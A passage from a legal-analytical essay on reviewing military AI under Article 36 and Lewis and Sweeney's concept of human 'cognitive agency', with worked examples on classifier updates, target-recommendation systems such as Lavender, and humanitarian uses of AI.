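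Buchan has the better reading of the text, since the word "new" would mean little if every weapon in service were permanently under review. But a state can apply his test to a learning system only if it monitors the system, because otherwise it cannot know when the system's behaviour has materially changed. A state could combine the two approaches, with technical staff monitoring the system throughout its life and lawyers making a new determination when the evidence shows a material change. The legal disagreement would remain, because if Article 36 itself requires review throughout a weapon's life, a state that stops monitoring is already in breach, whereas on Buchan's view it breaks the rule only when a material change goes without review.

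The ICRC's 2026 paper is more specific, stating that states must conduct a new review if an autonomous weapon's functioning changes, including through machine learning, in a way that affects how it selects or engages targets. The ICRC does not say how large the effect must be, and its paper does not cover decision-support systems.

### Nine small updates

Suppose a reviewer approves a classifier that mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. Developers then issue nine updates to keep up with the enemy's disguises. Each update helps the classifier find more hidden tanks but raises this error rate by half a percentage point, so it reaches 6.5% after the ninth. Out of 1,000 civilian vehicles, the approved version would misidentify 20 and the latest version 65.

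If the state compares each version with the one before it, it finds nine half-point increases in the error rate and may not consider any of them material. If it compares the latest version with the one the reviewer approved, the error rate has more than tripled. The approved version is the better baseline because it is the only one whose legality the state has determined. Buchan's test allows this comparison, though he does not specify a baseline. Under the ICRC's wording, the first update might require a new review if the classifier is part of an autonomous weapon, because the update changes which vehicles the weapon selects.

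The choice of baseline also affects whether anyone notices the problem. In separate tests on 1,000 civilian vehicles each, a rise from 20 errors to 25 could easily be chance, but a rise to 65 is almost certainly real. Testers who compare each version only with the one before it could dismiss every increase as chance.

The reviewer could use the kind of threshold Lewis has in mind to settle the matter in advance. The approval could require another review when the error rate reaches 3.5% and deactivation when it reaches 5%. The third update would then trigger a review of the classifier, and the sixth would trigger its deactivation.

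The fixed ceiling matters because each new review can reset the baseline. If the rule required only a new review after every rise of 1.5 points since the last approval, reviewers could approve the classifier at 3.5%, then at 5%, then at 6.5%, and each increase might look small compared with the last approved level.

These figures are invented, and a reviewer would have to justify real ones for a particular use. An error rate alone would not be enough. At the original 2%, the classifier would misidentify 200 of every 10,000 vehicles, so moving it from a quiet rural road to a busy city could endanger more civilians than all nine updates.

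### Conditions attached to an approval

A reviewer can guard against that kind of move by limiting where and how forces may use the system. Buchan's armed vehicle is accurate only at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, so a reviewer could approve it for those conditions alone. Under Australia's guide, a reviewer can find a weapon "generally lawful, but with the following employment considerations". The state can then write the conditions into its rules of engagement or operating procedures.

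The conditions have to be more precise than "low speed" or "good weather" to be usable. A reviewer might set a maximum speed, which the vehicle's software could enforce, and a minimum visibility, which the commander would have to check. The conditions also depend on the version the testers examined. If an update improves accuracy in rain, the weather restriction should stay until the reviewer has seen the new results. If an update makes the vehicle less accurate on gravel, a commander would be wrong to rely on the old checklist.

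Some conditions concern civilian harm rather than the physical surroundings. Israel has used a system called Where's Daddy? to track people to their homes, where a strike is more likely to succeed but may also kill civilians. Buchan would have a review require a careful assessment of expected civilian harm before each attack and stress the need to consider precautions, such as waiting until fewer civilians are present or choosing a less destructive munition.

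Conditions like these work only if commanders have time to apply them. Assaad and Dorsey think that Lavender and Gospel, which Israel has used to suggest people and buildings as targets in Gaza, could in principle pass a formal Article 36 review. They are more concerned about the volume of targets and the speed of the process. A commander who can carefully check five recommendations in a day may do little more than approve them when there are a hundred.

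### Reviews near the front

Frequent updates also raise the question of who should review them. McKee and Colclough describe the US Army's centralised process as "a single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with innovation like that seen in Ukraine. They suggest that legal advisers in individual units could conduct preliminary reviews, and propose that headquarters review a base system while lawyers in the theatre of war review later modifications. They also want the Army to decide when retraining a system on new enemy tactics requires another review.

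The base-system proposal gives local lawyers a fixed version to compare each update against, but those lawyers may lack the technical help they need with AI. Reviews closer to operations have some precedent. Vestner and Borgesano report that Germany reviews cyber tools alongside operational planning, and they consider this a useful model for AI.

States and specialists are still working out common guidance. The Australian government convened a third expert meeting on the subject in Geneva, and its report, *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, appeared in September 2025. Goussac and Liivoja have been preparing a set of good practices with other specialists. They urge states to plan where legal reviews fit into faster, repeated cycles of development and purchase.

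HLS PILAC reports that legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts at the ICRC's April 2026 exchange in Kyiv discussed what happens to legal reviews when people outside the traditional arms industry develop weapons, and how reviews can remain effective when developers continually update systems. Its account gives no agreed answers. Lewis focused on the people who use the systems, arguing that human decision-makers still have to carry out IHL obligations with sufficient "cognitive agency", meaning a conscientious and intentional operation of mind. He also introduced a new tool for analysing how they do so.

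## What the law requires of human minds

The term "cognitive agency", which Lewis used in Kyiv, developed from the first element of his 2019 list, the legal agency of humans. In the ICRC blog post that contained the list, he described this agency as "grounded in international law" but did not say which rules he meant. He tries to make the argument for that claim in his later work.

### From legal agency to cognitive agency

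In *Three Pathways to Secure Greater Respect for International Law concerning War Algorithms*, Lewis (2020) observed that states were concentrating on weapons, means and methods of warfare, and rarely considered AI that might help to detain people, protect civilians or give legal advice. He urged states to publish their positions on key legal issues, take measures about their own conduct and respond to the conduct of others. In a *Moscow Journal of International Law* article the same year, he looked for the general concepts lawyers need to apply legal responsibility across all these uses.

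In his 2022 chapter on "responsible AI", Lewis developed the idea further, arguing that existing law allows only humans to carry out a state's obligations, so a state may not hand any part of that role to an artificial agent. Those humans must sufficiently understand how a tool performs and what effects it has in the circumstances. They must also identify the applicable law, assess whether a planned use is legal, impose any limits the law requires and judge afterwards whether the use was lawful.

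Lewis is more cautious in the chapter's conclusion, calling humans the "(at least primary)" legal agents, which seems to leave room for a secondary artificial one. Lewis also cites the legal scholar Gregor Noll, who argues that law cannot govern algorithmic warfare at all. If Noll is right, better human understanding of the tools would not solve the problem.

### The two premises

In *Exercising Cognitive Agency*, a paper for PILAC, Lewis and Sweeney (2025) restate the argument as two premises, that only humans can administer the performance of a state's IHL obligations and that they must exercise cognitive agency when they do so. They present both as conditions of existing law, not as a new policy, though they qualify each with "arguably".

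They define cognitive agency as "a conscientious and intentional operation of mind" by one or more humans with legal capacity to act for the state. "Conscientious" means that these people are aware of the binding obligation when they act. "Intentional" means that they intend to administer its performance in good faith, including the thinking it requires. These people must also ensure that each cognitive task is done to a sufficient standard, whether by a human or, where the law permits, by a machine.

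These definitions are narrower than the everyday meanings. A careful officer who has never heard of the rule on proportionality would not be conscientious in this sense. A civilian deciding whether to flee a city may think hard, but is not performing a state's obligation. Lewis and Sweeney also separate cognitive agency from the mental state that a prosecutor must prove for a war crime.

The premise about humans rests on how states act. The UN's International Law Commission, quoting a 1923 advisory opinion, wrote that states "can act only by and through their agents and representatives". When states laid the foundations of this law, those agents could only be human. Lewis and Sweeney add that if no human was behind an AI system's conduct, lawyers could not attribute that conduct to the state, and nobody would be held responsible for a violation.

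In 2024 ten states, including the United States, Britain and Japan, likewise told the UN experts on autonomous weapons that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". Russia places responsibility on the official who assigns the weapon its mission and orders its use. These statements are good evidence that machines have no legal obligations, but weaker evidence about how much thinking humans must do, since under Russia's position an official could be responsible for a weapon that had chosen all its own targets.

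The premise about cognitive agency depends more on deduction. Lewis and Sweeney assert that every IHL obligation requires certain cognitive tasks and a conscientious, intentional mind. They concede that cognitive agency is not a recognised legal term and that legal doctrine does not expressly treat it as a condition of performing an obligation.

Lewis and Sweeney's claim is most convincing for rules that call for judgment, such as the rule on proportionality, which depends on what harm and advantage an attacker expects. It is less convincing for flat prohibitions. A soldier who has never heard of the ban on poisoned weapons complies with it by never using one. They say that what counts as cognitive agency depends on the rule, but for a ban like this the term would have to mean almost nothing.

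### Administering an obligation and executing a task

Lewis and Sweeney acknowledge two counterarguments. There may be too little evidence that existing law reserves legal agency to humans. Even if the law once assumed this, the assumption may be outdated, since machines might now do some of the required tasks better than people.

Lewis and Sweeney report finding no state that says an artificial agent can administer IHL obligations. They accept that this silence does not prove agreement, but argue that the existing position may stand until states deliberately act to change the law. Outside armed conflict, corporations, rivers and, in one Argentine case, a puma have received some form of legal status, but Lewis and Sweeney found no AI system with legal rights or duties.

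They answer the point about better machines by distinguishing between administering an obligation and executing a task within it. A program might count the civilians near a target more accurately than any officer, but the officer would still be carrying out the state's duty. In a 2025 paper on military AI, the ICRC likewise says that machines may perform certain technical tasks while the humans using them must comply with the law. But the ICRC goes further and says that IHL requires individuals to make the legal determinations themselves.

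Because of this distinction, a machine does not become a legal agent by being good at a task. A laboratory instrument may detect a disease more reliably than a doctor, but the doctor still owes the patient a duty of care.

A critic can accept all this and still defend extensive automation. An officer who knows the law might study a system's test results, conclude in good faith that it performs every task well enough, and switch it on. The officer would arguably have administered the obligation, even though no person considered each particular attack. Lewis and Sweeney's definition does not clearly exclude this, because it allows machines to execute tasks where the law permits, and they do not say in the paper where that is. The reply therefore helps establish who must answer for an attack, but not how closely that person must consider it.

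The human side of the theory can also be challenged. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems*, a post from a 2025 series, argues that IHL assumes an idealised decision-maker who is free of emotion and bias and sufficiently aware of what the technology is producing. Lewis and Sweeney recognise that sleep deprivation, noise and the threat of injury impair soldiers' thinking. But an officer who is aware of the law and acts in good faith could still trust a screen too much and accept a bad recommendation. Much therefore depends on the "sufficient standard" for each task, which their paper does not specify.

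### Eight tasks in one attack

Lewis and Sweeney illustrate the theory with the rule on proportionality, which they break into eight cognitive tasks. The table applies the tasks to a hypothetical strike on an ammunition depot beside a block of flats.

| Cognitive task | In the hypothetical strike | What it mainly involves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gather information about civilians | Drone footage shows people entering the flats | Facts |
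| 2. Gather information about civilian objects | The flats and a water pump are within range of the blast | Facts |
| 3. Gather information about the military advantage and assess it | Losing the depot might delay an enemy assault by two days | Facts and evaluation |
| 4. Consider whether the information is good enough | The footage is nine hours old | Judgment about evidence |
| 5. Work out the expected civilian harm | Six deaths and the loss of the pump | Prediction of facts |
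| 6. Judge what harm would be excessive | How much harm a two-day delay could justify | Value judgment |
| 7. Compare the expected harm with the advantage | Whether six deaths and the loss of the pump are too much | Values applied to facts |
| 8. Refrain from launching an excessive attack | The commander cancels or changes the strike | Decision |

Software could be most useful for the factual tasks. Lewis and Sweeney even suggest that commanders perhaps ought to rely on well-validated AI in some situations, such as when it shows more fully and accurately where civilians are. But if twenty people have returned to the flats since the drone flew over, the estimate of six deaths will be wrong, and a sensible value judgment based on it may lead to an unlawful attack.

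More data would not settle the sixth task. Two commanders could agree on every fact about the depot and still disagree about whether a two-day delay justifies six deaths. A program could apply a ceiling of ten deaths, but the person who set that ceiling would have made a value judgment before knowing what this strike would achieve. Lewis and Sweeney allow several people to exercise cognitive agency together, so that person's thinking could count, but someone would still have to consider the advantage of attacking this particular depot.

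Suppose the software completes the first seven tasks and displays the word "proportionate", and an officer approves the strike without considering anything else. Lewis and Sweeney say that mere "rubber stamping" would arguably not be an exercise of cognitive agency, because it lacks an adequate conscientious and intentional operation of mind. On this view, the approval is defective even if the software was right. A second officer might instead notice the age of the footage and send another drone before approving the same strike.

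Most real decisions will fall between these two. The paper does not say what the officer must do to pass, and speed alone is a poor test because soldiers under fire often have to decide quickly.

The paper's other example is detention. Officials usually have more time for these decisions, so one who merely approved a computer's list of dangerous people could hardly use the pace of battle as an excuse. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a state may intern protected foreign civilians on its territory only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary". Lewis and Sweeney again identify eight tasks, from defining a security threat to reconsidering each detention at least twice a year.

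### Who makes the value judgments

In 2019 Lewis wanted reviewers to check that value judgments stayed with humans, but he did not claim the law required this. The 2025 paper makes a stronger claim about the law but is less definite about machines.

Lewis and Sweeney consider two ways to treat value judgments. One would recognise a separate moral agency that the law arguably reserves to humans. They adopt the other, which includes moral agency within cognitive agency. A human must therefore exercise cognitive agency over the judgment that harm is excessive, but Lewis and Sweeney do not decide whether AI may carry out part or all of that task.

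Lewis and Sweeney leave this question to states and expect a range of answers. Some states might reserve every cognitive task for humans working without AI, while others might permit extensive reliance on AI under certain conditions. A state might also require a particular kind or degree of human thought for value judgments. Lewis and Sweeney ask governments to state their positions publicly, a request Lewis also made in 2020.

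This openness makes the theory easier for states with different policies to accept, but it gives a reviewer less to apply. A program that determines without human input what counts as excessive would raise an obvious concern under the 2019 element, whereas under the 2025 paper the reviewer would first need to know the state's position on delegating that judgment.

### What the idea could mean for legal reviews

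The 2025 paper does not apply cognitive agency to Article 36. Lewis comes closer in his 2022 chapter, where he requires humans to assess the legality of an AI tool before using it and cites his 2019 list at that point. He made the connection directly at the Kyiv meeting on legal reviews where, according to HLS PILAC, he called for people to spell out how humans keep exercising sufficient cognitive agency in practice under specific IHL obligations. He also introduced a structured tool, then unfinished, to help lawyers, engineers and military staff with that analysis. PILAC does not appear to have published the tool.

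The consequences for a reviewer must therefore be inferred. An Article 36 review determines whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. If cognitive agency is a condition of legality, a weapon that leaves no room for it in normal use would be unlawful in those circumstances. Lewis and Sweeney support part of this reasoning by saying that states may need to limit or prohibit certain uses of AI to preserve cognitive agency.

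Rubber stamping can be a fault of the weapon's design as well as of the officer. A review covers normal or expected use, so the reviewer need not assume that officers will neglect their duties, but the design can make neglect the expected result. If a recommendation expires after 20 seconds and a trained officer needs four minutes to check it, the reviewer can foresee that officers will approve recommendations unchecked.

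A reviewer could test this by mixing 20 faulty recommendations with 180 sound ones and counting how many faulty ones trained officers reject. If the officers miss most of them at the planned pace but catch nearly all at a slower one, the reviewer could approve the system with a limit on recommendations per hour. This test would measure whether officers detect errors, which is only indirect evidence of what goes on in their minds.

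The theory may also apply to the review itself, because Article 36 is an IHL obligation and Lewis and Sweeney say that every such obligation requires cognitive agency. If so, a state could not let an AI model assess a software update and have an official sign the result without reading it. The theory would still permit a reviewer to use AI for some of the work. This limit matters because frequent updates give states a strong reason to automate reviews. Lewis and Sweeney do not discuss this case.

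### Whether decision-support systems need a review

Cognitive agency matters most where a human still makes the decision, as with software that recommends targets. Buchan argues that such software is a means of warfare and therefore must be reviewed under Article 36, citing Israel's Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy? as examples.

Lavender combines data to mark suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones, as potential targets. Human analysts check its suggestions, senior intelligence officers choose the targets, and other personnel decide when, where and how to attack. Gospel's suggestions go through similar checks, and the operators of Where's Daddy? decide whether and when to strike. Although none of the three systems fires a weapon and humans make the final decision, Buchan considers them means of warfare because they help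 their operators identify enemy forces and structures, which directly affects Israel's offensive capability.

Buchan excludes software that maps terrain or helps ships and aircraft to navigate from legal review, but the boundary is not always clear. He relies on a test from other commentators under which a surveillance system needs review if it collects and processes information "used in the targeting process". A terrain map could meet that test if planners used it to choose the angle of a strike. Buchan's own reasoning suggests a narrower test of whether the tool helps to identify what to attack. Even that test would be hard to apply to a general-purpose language model that both summarises supply reports and suggests targets.

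The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska reaches a similar conclusion through different reasoning. According to Buchan, she implies that decision-support systems can be means of warfare but concludes that they are at least methods of warfare, which also require review.

The classification matters more in the United States, which does not review means of warfare in general. A 1979 US Army regulation defines a weapon system as including only components with "a direct injuring or damaging effect" on people or property. A program like Lavender, which runs on a computer far from any launcher, would probably fall outside that definition. The United States could therefore review a missile without reviewing the software that recommends whom to kill with it.

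Buchan's interpretation of common Article 1 would close this gap, because the duty he finds there binds the United States and covers means of warfare as well as weapons.

### The test applied to humanitarian work

Lewis has also extended the theory to activities that Article 36 does not cover. Lewis and Wiheba (2026), in *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, propose five considerations for governments:

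1. which IHL obligations and humanitarian objectives are involved;
2. which cognitive tasks those obligations require;
3. what role AI would play in those tasks;
4. whether the use of AI would help, change or damage the humanitarian nature and aims of the work;
5. whether a legally responsible human could still exercise sufficient cognitive agency.

All but the fourth of these considerations could apply to a targeting system with little change. They are the clearest published indication of how PILAC would use its theory, although Lewis and Wiheba do not present them as the tool from Kyiv.

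In one hypothetical case, fighting has displaced hundreds of thousands of people, and a liaison officer may use a model that forecasts food shortages and suggests delivery routes. Lewis and Wiheba ask whether the officer would treat its output as background information, as a presumptive recommendation or as decisive. The model might reveal needs officials had overlooked, but it might also favour some groups because its data are old or come from places without a war. The officer should understand the tool's limits and challenge its output where necessary.

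That requirement is more concrete than anything in the 2025 definition. Lewis and Wiheba say sufficient cognitive agency includes evaluating relevant information, exercising judgment where warranted and taking responsibility for the resulting decision. But they set no threshold for "sufficient" and deliberately avoid categorical conclusions about which uses of AI are acceptable.

Their second case concerns facial recognition at a food distribution site. The application compares each person's face with a database of people eligible for aid and reports a match, a non-match or uncertainty. IHL forbids adverse distinction in humanitarian relief, so higher error rates for one group could create a legal problem as well as leave people hungry. The database could also expose people to surveillance or attack if someone misused it later.

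If the application wrongly rejected 1% of 20,000 eligible people, 200 would depend on an official to correct the mistake. Lewis and Wiheba say the official may need to recognise when a non-match should not lead to exclusion. An official who can question the person, check other records and hand over food despite the result has a real chance to exercise cognitive agency, unlike one who can only read the result aloud.
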